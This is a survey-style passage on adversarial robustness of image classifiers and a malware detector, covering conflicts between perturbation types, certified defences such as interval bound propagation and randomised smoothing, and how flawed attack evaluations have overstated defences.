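- Start with an input of class −1. The $\ell_1$ attacker spends the whole budget of 2 on reversing the strong feature, which now looks like that of class +1. The weak features are unchanged and still look like class −1.

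The two altered inputs have the same probability distribution but different correct labels. Any answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of them, so its error rates in the two cases sum to at least 1. Swapping the classes gives the same result, so the error rate averaged over the two kinds of perturbation is at least one half. More training data or a larger network would not help, because the argument applies to every possible classifier.

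Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for small rotations and shifts of an image. These can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, such as 49 for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. A classifier that ignores those positions withstands the shifts but has to rely on the weak features, which a small change to every pixel can reverse. The error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

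### Training on several kinds at once

To test whether real images show the same conflict, Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on two kinds of perturbation. For each training image, they generated one adversarial example of each kind, then trained either on both or only on the one with the higher loss. They first had to design a better $\ell_1$ attack, because standard PGD changes only one pixel value per step under that norm.

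The table gives accuracy when the attacker may choose the more harmful kind of perturbation for each image. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 4/255, half the usual one. The last row gives the accuracy a single network could reach if resisting one kind of perturbation did not lower its accuracy against the other.

| Perturbations used in training | Attacker chooses $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ | Attacker chooses $\ell_\infty$ or rotation and shift |
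|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both examples of each image | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| The more harmful example of each image | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations had 71.0% accuracy against them, which fell to 16.4% once the attacker could also use $\ell_1$ perturbations. Training on both kinds recovered most of the loss but stayed about five points below the best possible figure. This conflict is much milder than the one in the proof and may have a different cause. The networks trained on both kinds reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both kinds.

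The result was worse on MNIST. Networks trained separately against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ perturbations resisted them well, but a network trained on all three had only about 50% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among them. It had again learned threshold filters, which stopped the $\ell_\infty$ attack and masked the gradients that the other two attacks needed. PGD training had reached a low loss partly through this masking, so training on a many-step attack does not always prevent the gradient masking known from one-step training. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that need no gradients, but acknowledge that this would take a lot of computation.

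*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes a single search over all the norms. At each step, the algorithm computes one candidate change for each norm, projects it back into that norm's permitted set, and continues from the candidate with the highest loss. Tramèr and Boneh's method runs a complete search for each norm and compares only the final results. Because the combined search can switch norms between steps, it can reach perturbations that the separate searches miss.

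A network that resists each kind of perturbation separately may not resist a mixture. For example, an attacker can rotate an image by half the permitted angle and then change its pixels by up to half the permitted $\ell_\infty$ distance. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker choose the proportions, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although these networks had trained on both kinds of perturbation.

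Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes did less harm, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. If the two full budgets can shift the classifier's score by $a$ and $b$, a mixture shifts it by $\beta a + (1-\beta) b$, which is never more than the larger of the two. Networks are close to linear near their training data, so roughly the same applies to them. The argument does not cover rotation, which moves pixels instead of adding to their values.

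### Perturbations that nobody trained on

Training on a union of perturbation sets still requires the designer to know which sets to include. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) argues that real attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to small norm-bounded changes or to keep using the same method. It introduces ImageNet-UA, which tests ImageNet classifiers on attacks they did not see in training, including four new ones. Existing defences provided little robustness to these attacks, and the usual $\ell_\infty$ tests gave a narrow picture of how robust a classifier was.

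In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found the same pattern outside image recognition, in malware detection. They trained versions of a detector that converts Windows programs into images and is periodically updated as new malware appears, then attacked them with two methods. PGD had full access to the detector and could slightly change every pixel of the image. MalGuise, published in 2024, had access only to the detector's score and altered the program itself. It reroutes function calls through an added section of the file and inserts instructions that have no effect, so the program still works.

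The table shows how often each attack got malware past the detector, counting only programs that every version of the detector had caught before the attack. The last column shows how much unaltered malware each version caught.

| Examples used in training | PGD at 8/255 succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
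| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Training on MalGuise examples cut that attack's success rate by more than half but gave no protection against PGD. Training on PGD examples made no clear difference to MalGuise, whose success rates against the detectors not trained on it differed by less than the month-to-month variation. The detector trained at a perturbation budget of 2/255 let through 3.2% of PGD attacks at that budget but 75.9% at 8/255.

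Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the threat as well as the model. PGD and MalGuise use different perturbations, but PGD also had more information about the detector, which might explain why it defeated the detector trained on MalGuise examples. Extra information can't explain why MalGuise, which had less, did about as well against the PGD-trained detectors as against the undefended one. PGD's 100% success rate probably overstates the practical danger, because PGD altered the image made from the program, and an attacker would still need a working program that produces such an image.

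### The CIFAR-10 record

Researchers have made the most progress on the perturbation set that Mądry and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, which allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Bartoldson and colleagues set that record in 2024 with a network that classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. The top five entries all rely on 50 million to 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images.

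Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more data and larger networks could raise this figure. They trained eight networks of different sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images each and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants chosen to fit the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. Better synthetic images lower both $B$ and $E$. The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

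The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record network used somewhat more than $10^{21}$ operations, so this estimate extrapolates by almost a factor of a billion, and it assumes that the training method and family of networks stay the same. It is stronger evidence that scaling up this method is impractical than that 90% is a hard limit.

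Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether people could do better than their network, which AutoAttack had made misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of those images and were right on about 64% of them on average. If they would also have been right on every image that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

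Some of the altered images no longer showed what their label said. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one confident rater, gave the original label. By this standard 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, for example a different animal. The rest were too unclear to recognise. A norm ball is supposed to contain only changes that leave the correct class the same, but this assumption failed for about 7% of the test images.

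The human result may match the predicted plateau partly by coincidence. Three raters from one research team are a small sample, and they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not the raters, so the comparison favours people.

Removing invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 percentage points either way, so invalid images do not explain why the network does worse than people.

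## Certified defences and what their proofs leave out

Adversarial training protects against other search methods only if PGD came close to finding the worst permitted change, and running more attacks cannot prove that it did. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small network on an image of a handwritten 8, using 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts and changing each pixel by at most 0.1. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an 8, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a 2.

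A certified defence rules out such misses with a proof that covers every perturbation in the set. Its certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Verifiers, the programs that look for such proofs, are either exact but too slow for large networks, or faster but sometimes inconclusive.

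### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every number inside the network, wide enough to contain each value the number could take under a permitted change. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, each input starts with a range that extends $\epsilon$ either side of its actual value. If the ranges entering a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, a layer that computes $Wx + b$ produces ranges with

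$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the weights without their signs. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero. Its output never falls as its input rises, so applying the unit to the two ends of a range gives the new range.

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one score, which answers "cat" when the score is positive:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5.$$

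For the input (0.6, 0.2), the units give 0.8 and 0.4, so the score is 0.7 and the answer is "cat". The table shows the ranges for two budgets.

| Quantity | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| $h_1$ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
| $s$ | 0.3 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

With a budget of 0.1, the score cannot fall below 0.3, so no permitted change alters the answer. With a budget of 0.2, IBP's range includes negative scores, so it gives no certificate, although the answer is safe. Every permitted input has $x_1 \ge x_2$, so the score equals $2x_1 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.3. IBP misses this because it bounds the two units separately. It combines the lowest value of $h_1$, which requires $x_2 = 0$, with the lowest value of $h_2$, which requires $x_2 = 0.4$, but no input satisfies both.

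In an ordinary deep network, these overestimates build up from layer to layer and can make the final range useless. Gowal and colleagues therefore train the network to have tight ranges. They compute the loss from the worst logits the ranges allow, with the correct class at its lowest and every other class at its highest, and slowly raise the budget from zero. Computing the ranges takes about as long as running the network twice. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone gave an upper bound of 68.44% on one such network's error rate, and a much slower solver lowered the bound only to 67.96%.

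De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the loosest bounds have worked best for training, because they change more smoothly as the weights change. Training on IBP bounds alone greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, so recent methods combine the IBP loss, which overestimates the worst case, with the loss on PGD examples, which underestimates it. After training, a verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately.

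### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's layers. They take any base classifier $f$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, and return the class that $f$ chooses most often. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change with a Euclidean length below

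$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the majority answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01,

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\left(2.326 - (-2.326)\right) \approx 1.16.$$

The proof considers the worst case among all base classifiers that answer "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies. For a given change to the image, this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. The boundary lies 2.326 standard deviations of the noise, or about 1.16, from the image, which leaves 99% of the noisy copies on the "cat" side. If an attacker moves the image a distance of 1 towards the boundary, "cat" still gets 63% of the votes, and at 1.16 the vote is tied. Every other base classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well, so the formula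 needs no assumptions about the network's design.

Expectation over transformation, which broke earlier randomised defences, cannot break this guarantee, because the proof already concerns the majority over all possible draws.

The sampling takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability with 99.9% confidence. For each image, the procedure therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius. Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on the graphics card they used.

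The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only $0.001^{1/n}$. With noise of 0.5, the largest radius is then about 0.75 for 100 copies and 1.9 for 100,000.

Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this by moving an image to where the vote is almost tied. The certificate rules out a different majority answer within the radius, but it does not prevent abstention.

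*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a guarantee that requires less computation and keeps the rate of certification failures over test inputs below a chosen level. The version requiring the least computation uses one pass through the network for each image in a small calibration set. Because the guarantee is about the average input, it is weaker if an attacker can choose which inputs to submit.

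Adding more noise allows certificates with a larger radius but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, the best noise level gave 12% certified and 44% clean accuracy. With a redesigned network, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2, compared with 19% for Cohen and colleagues at the same noise level.

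A diffusion model can help by removing noise from each copy before the base classifier classifies it. The proof still holds because the base classifier may include any processing. But according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the diffusion model can misestimate the noise at larger radii, which makes the smoothed classifier perform worse.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

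Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both bounds on robust accuracy in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. For each task, they trained one seven-layer network adversarially, then trained a second network of the same design to match the first one's probabilities while keeping its own IBP ranges tight. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and all perturbation budgets are $\ell_\infty$ limits.

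| Task and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
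| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros don't show that the networks lack robustness, because the verifier did not complete a proof for any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. For the certified CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the two bounds are less than one percentage point apart, so AutoAttack missed very few errors. This network's accuracy was about five points lower under attack and 20 points lower on clean images than with adversarial training.

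The best certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison was 40.39%, far below the 73.71% that the RobustBench record holder achieves under attack. Much of this gap probably comes from the record holder's size and very large synthetic training set rather than from certification, since the small adversarially trained network in the table reached only 41.99% under AutoAttack.

The network with 40.39% certified accuracy, SortNet, has a design that limits how fast its scores can change. If the list of scores never changes by more than $L$ times the Euclidean length of a change to the input, the answer is safe within

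$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and scores of 3 and 2, the certified radius is about 0.71. SortNet needs the version for $\ell_\infty$ changes, which has 2 in place of $\sqrt{2}$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that designers usually keep $L$ at 1 by building every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change. The certificate then requires only one pass through the network and no random sampling.

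Networks of this kind used to be small, mostly with at most 32 million weights. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes versions with one to two billion. On ImageNet, these improved certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 by up to eight percentage points over earlier networks of the same kind.

### Changes outside the certified set

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) calculate how much protection a certificate gives when the attacker uses a different norm. A certificate with Euclidean radius $R$ covers every $\ell_\infty$ change up to $R/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. The radius of 1.16 from the worked example gives

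$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx \frac{5.4}{255}$$

for a CIFAR-10 image, which is less than the usual budget of 8/255. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same certificate covers only about 0.8/255. Changing every value by 1/255, roughly what Goodfellow and colleagues did to the panda, would take the picture outside the certified region. Such a change might be harmless, but the proof no longer applies.

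*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 21.0%, while networks certified for that budget kept about 35%. At 2/255, its accuracy was 68.8%, higher than the figure of about 66% for networks certified for that budget. A network can therefore resist changes beyond those its certificate covers, but the only evidence for this is that the attacks tested failed, and a stronger attack might succeed.

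Cullen and colleagues, like Goodfellow, object that real attackers need not stay inside a norm ball, and add that many certificates cover too small a region to rule out changes that people cannot see. Some researchers have responded by proving robustness for other perturbation sets. *CertMask* (2025) certifies image classifiers against an attacker who covers a square patch of the picture, up to 3% of the pixels on ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with other kinds of noise, which can certify regions of other shapes, and also notes several negative results for smoothing. These methods make certificates more relevant to particular attacks, but the designer must still choose the perturbation set in advance.

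### Whether the certified answer is right

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 for every input. Smoothing would certify every answer, including the wrong ones. Certified accuracy avoids the problem on a test set because it counts only correct answers, but a deployed system has no labels to check against. Brau and colleagues accept the limitation and say no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

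An attacker can also produce an altered image that is itself certified. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by how far around the altered image Cohen and colleagues' procedure certifies the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a deployer cannot use a certificate to determine whether someone has attacked the input. They regard a missing certificate as the only reliable signal.

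*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replies that if the certified radius is large enough, any perturbation already present did not change the label. Suppose a system receives an image and certifies its label within a Euclidean distance of 1.16, and the attacker could have changed the original by at most 1. The original then lies inside the certified region and must have the same label. The deployer can therefore rule out a successful attack, but still doesn't know whether one was attempted or whether the label is correct.

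This reply is valid only if the attacker stayed within the assumed budget. To produce a wrong answer that is also certified, the attacker must make a larger change, because regions certified for different classes cannot overlap. If the original and altered images each have a certified radius of 1.16, they must be at least 2.32 apart. An attacker who can make a change that large may still succeed, and the certificate does not show how much the image was changed.

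Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may help attackers who can see them. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip all smaller changes, since none of them can cause an error. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The proof is still valid, but it only establishes a minimum size for a harmful change, not how much work it takes to find one.

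They worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, leaving them with "security theater". They consider the counterarguments that partial protection is still an improvement and that certificates are currently meant for technical users who can understand their limits. They answer that non-technical decision-makers may overestimate the protection. They also describe certification projects as at an early stage of technical readiness, so little is probably known yet about how organisations use certificates in practice.

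## How testing lets attack-specific defences look general

Most defences come without a certificate, so the evidence for them is a list of attacks that failed. The designer usually chooses those attacks, and a poor choice can make a defence against one attack look like a defence against all attacks.

### The order of moves

Designers publish a defence, and attackers then study it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why this order matters. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attack depends on the model's weights, the distribution changes whenever the defender trains a new model.

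Suppose that there are only two attacks and that three defences keep the following accuracy against them.

| Defence | Under attack 1 | Under attack 2 | Average | Under the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Defence A ranks first under attack 1 and B ranks first under attack 2, but an attacker who chooses the attack after seeing the defence leaves A and B with 10% each and C with 60%. If many research groups try ideas and publish whatever scores best under attack 1, the published defences will tend to resemble A, even if every group reports its results honestly.

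Averaging accuracy over more attacks can still make an attack-specific defence look general. A defence that keeps 90% accuracy under nine weak attacks and 0% under a strong one averages 81%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists this kind of averaging among the shortcomings of DeepSec, an earlier benchmark.

The attacker can also choose a different attack for each image. Let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the model classifies image $x_i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

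$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_a(x_i) \;\leq\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(x_i).$$

Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand side, which counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. For defence C this figure is between 20% and 60%, because two groups that each contain 60% of the images must share at least 20% of the images. For A and B it is at most 10%, so C still does best.

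Athalye and colleagues compare running a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on held-out test data. A designer who changes the defence in response to the attack needs a new attack, because the old one was not designed against the whole of the revised defence.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive testing rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of an undefended model.

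Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample. But the team chose them before attacking any of them and reported every result, so it did not pick only defences that had failed.

The attacks needed no new techniques. They were close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, and simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. One defence, a generative classifier, combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. Only one of the four terms differed much between classes, and an ordinary PGD attack on that term reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%. Matching an image's internal features to those of a clean image from another class then fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier and its detector together every time.

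Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others stopped too soon. One defence combined several networks trained to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 0.01. The table shows how that accuracy changed as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack.

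| Attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten steps of PGD, as in the original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of the Brendel-Bethge attack | 0% |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The defence's designers had tested it against a long list of attacks, but three of these were variants of PGD that each ran for ten steps. Their similar results were therefore little evidence that other attacks would fail.

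A different error is to maximise a loss that does not measure success. One of the thirteen defences was a detector that adds random noise $\eta$ to an image and checks how much the logits change. For the predicted class $y$ and each other class $i$, it computes

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[Z_i(x+\eta) - Z_y(x+\eta)\right] + \left(Z_y(x) - Z_i(x)\right)$$

and rejects the image if the total is too large. PGD makes the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer, which makes the second term unusually large. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops near the decision boundary, where noise easily alters the answer, so the first term becomes large. Running either attack for longer would not help it evade the detector.

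Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the altered image's logits to those of a clean image from another class. This reduced the detection rate from the claimed 71.4% to 17%, and to zero when they also averaged over the noise. The defence's designers had also tried averaging, but with PGD's usual objective.

Averaging at the wrong stage can also weaken an attack. Another defence, mixup inference, blends each input with randomly chosen images and averages the model's predictions. Its designers tested it by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradients at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the same model scored without the defence.

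Later work suggests that adaptive attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that searches over combinations of known attack components. In tests on 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them and did about as well or better on the rest. The language-model agents in AutoAdvExBench have since broken a minority of that benchmark's real-world defences.

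### Checks that can expose a weak attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends a list of checks, many of which compare the results of two attacks whose relationship the tester knows in advance.

| Expected result | Likely problem if it does not hold |
|---|---|
| Many steps succeed at least as often as one step | The many-step attack has a bug or a poor step size |
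| Doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate | The attack stopped too early |
| A larger perturbation budget never lowers the success rate | The search is faulty |
| An unlimited budget gives a 100% success rate | The tester is applying the attack incorrectly |
| Gradient-free attacks succeed on almost no image where gradient-based attacks fail | The defence masks gradients |
| The attack succeeds when the defence's random choices are fixed | Something other than randomness is stopping the attack |

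The check with an unlimited budget is easy to apply. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

One of the thirteen defences, based on error-correcting codes, reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. Its designers cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but the accuracy that remained showed that the attack had failed. Tramèr and colleagues removed numerically unstable operations from the defence's implementation and used a stronger attack, which reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

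Passing the checks does not show that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every check. The checks detect inconsistencies between attacks, so they miss any error that none of the attacks tried can find.

The mistakes continued after the list appeared. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a defence that broke after one line of code was corrected. In Sabre's original evaluation, accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, which fails the first check in the table. The evaluation included no adaptive or gradient-free attack. It also reported 30% accuracy for PGD-based adversarial training at a budget of 0.3, when the correct figure is above 90%, and this made Sabre look better.

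A faulty test can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) notes that adaptive attacks can contain bugs, and describes one that let the perturbation grow with each stage of the attack, up to $k$ times the permitted 8/255 after $k$ stages. Checking the size of the final perturbation would catch this bug.

Independent re-evaluation can find such errors, but few researchers do it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They urged designers to publish code and trained models, noting that Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long re-implementing defences as attacking them.

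### What standard tests solved

RobustBench addresses the problem of designers choosing their own attacks. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, with the same settings and perturbation budget for every model on a given leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. Croce and colleagues retested published defences and found that several papers had greatly overstated robust accuracy.

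To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues restricted which defences could enter:

- The model's gradient must generally not be zero, because gradient-based attacks then fail and gradient-free ones are less effective.
- The model must give the same output every time it receives the same input, because randomness makes gradients noisy and changes what robust accuracy means.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem for each input, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes too much computation.

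These rules exclude randomised smoothing and many purifiers. Croce and colleagues found that the top entries were all variants of adversarial training, but the leaderboard doesn't show that adversarial training beats the excluded methods. They acknowledge the possible bias and say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. They also knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients.

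A fixed public test creates a new problem because designers know the attack before they choose a defence. A designer can try many variants and keep the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, much as a designer who knows only attack 1 would choose defence A. To reduce this risk, RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, like the one that exposed the inflated scores for MeanSparse. AutoAttack also displays a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks.

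The k-winners-take-all defence shows how much a standard test can overestimate robustness. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy for the model on RobustBench. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, but the extra restarts showed that this figure was also far too high. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained version with a reported accuracy of 50.0%. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to smooth out its jumps, and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

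Attack designers can also overfit to a standard test. Many test their attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, on which the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points in 2021. Croce and colleagues therefore recommend testing new attacks on many models.

### Unreliable attack software

The reliability of a standard test is limited by the quality of its software. The 102 attacks compared in *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) were implementations of only 20 different attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. Each implementation could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image.

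The version of Auto-PGD that scored only 26% on CIFAR-10 used five random starts, where the original code used one. Extra starts normally strengthen an attack, but here they used up the permitted passes before the search reached smaller changes, so part of the gap comes from the limit on computation. On ImageNet, the original code was weaker, scoring 39.1% under the $\ell_\infty$ norm while a library version with a different default loss scored 97.0%, so neither the original code nor a popular library is always the safer choice.

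One library's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack failed the unlimited-budget check, succeeding on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Yet Tramèr and colleagues had used this attack to remove the last few percentage points of the ensemble's accuracy, after preparing suitable starting images with PGD. AttackBench runs attacks with their default settings, so it measures how well each implementation works without such preparation. It can help a tester choose an implementation, but the tester still has to adapt the attack to the defence.

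In their 2025 summary of the project, Cinà and colleagues connect these findings to the European Union's AI Act, which sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. A certification based on tests with a faulty attack may be invalid.

### Whether the tests describe real attackers

Some researchers object that the attackers in these tests are unrealistic. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defences study toy games unrelated to a specific security problem. They describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers do not mind visible changes as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who claims a security benefit to give at least one plausible scenario in which an attacker would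 face the assumed limits.

The usual test limits an attacker to a perturbation set, meaning a fixed range of allowed changes to the input. A real attacker who can make larger changes isn't bound by that limit, so a defence might do worse in practice than its test results suggest.

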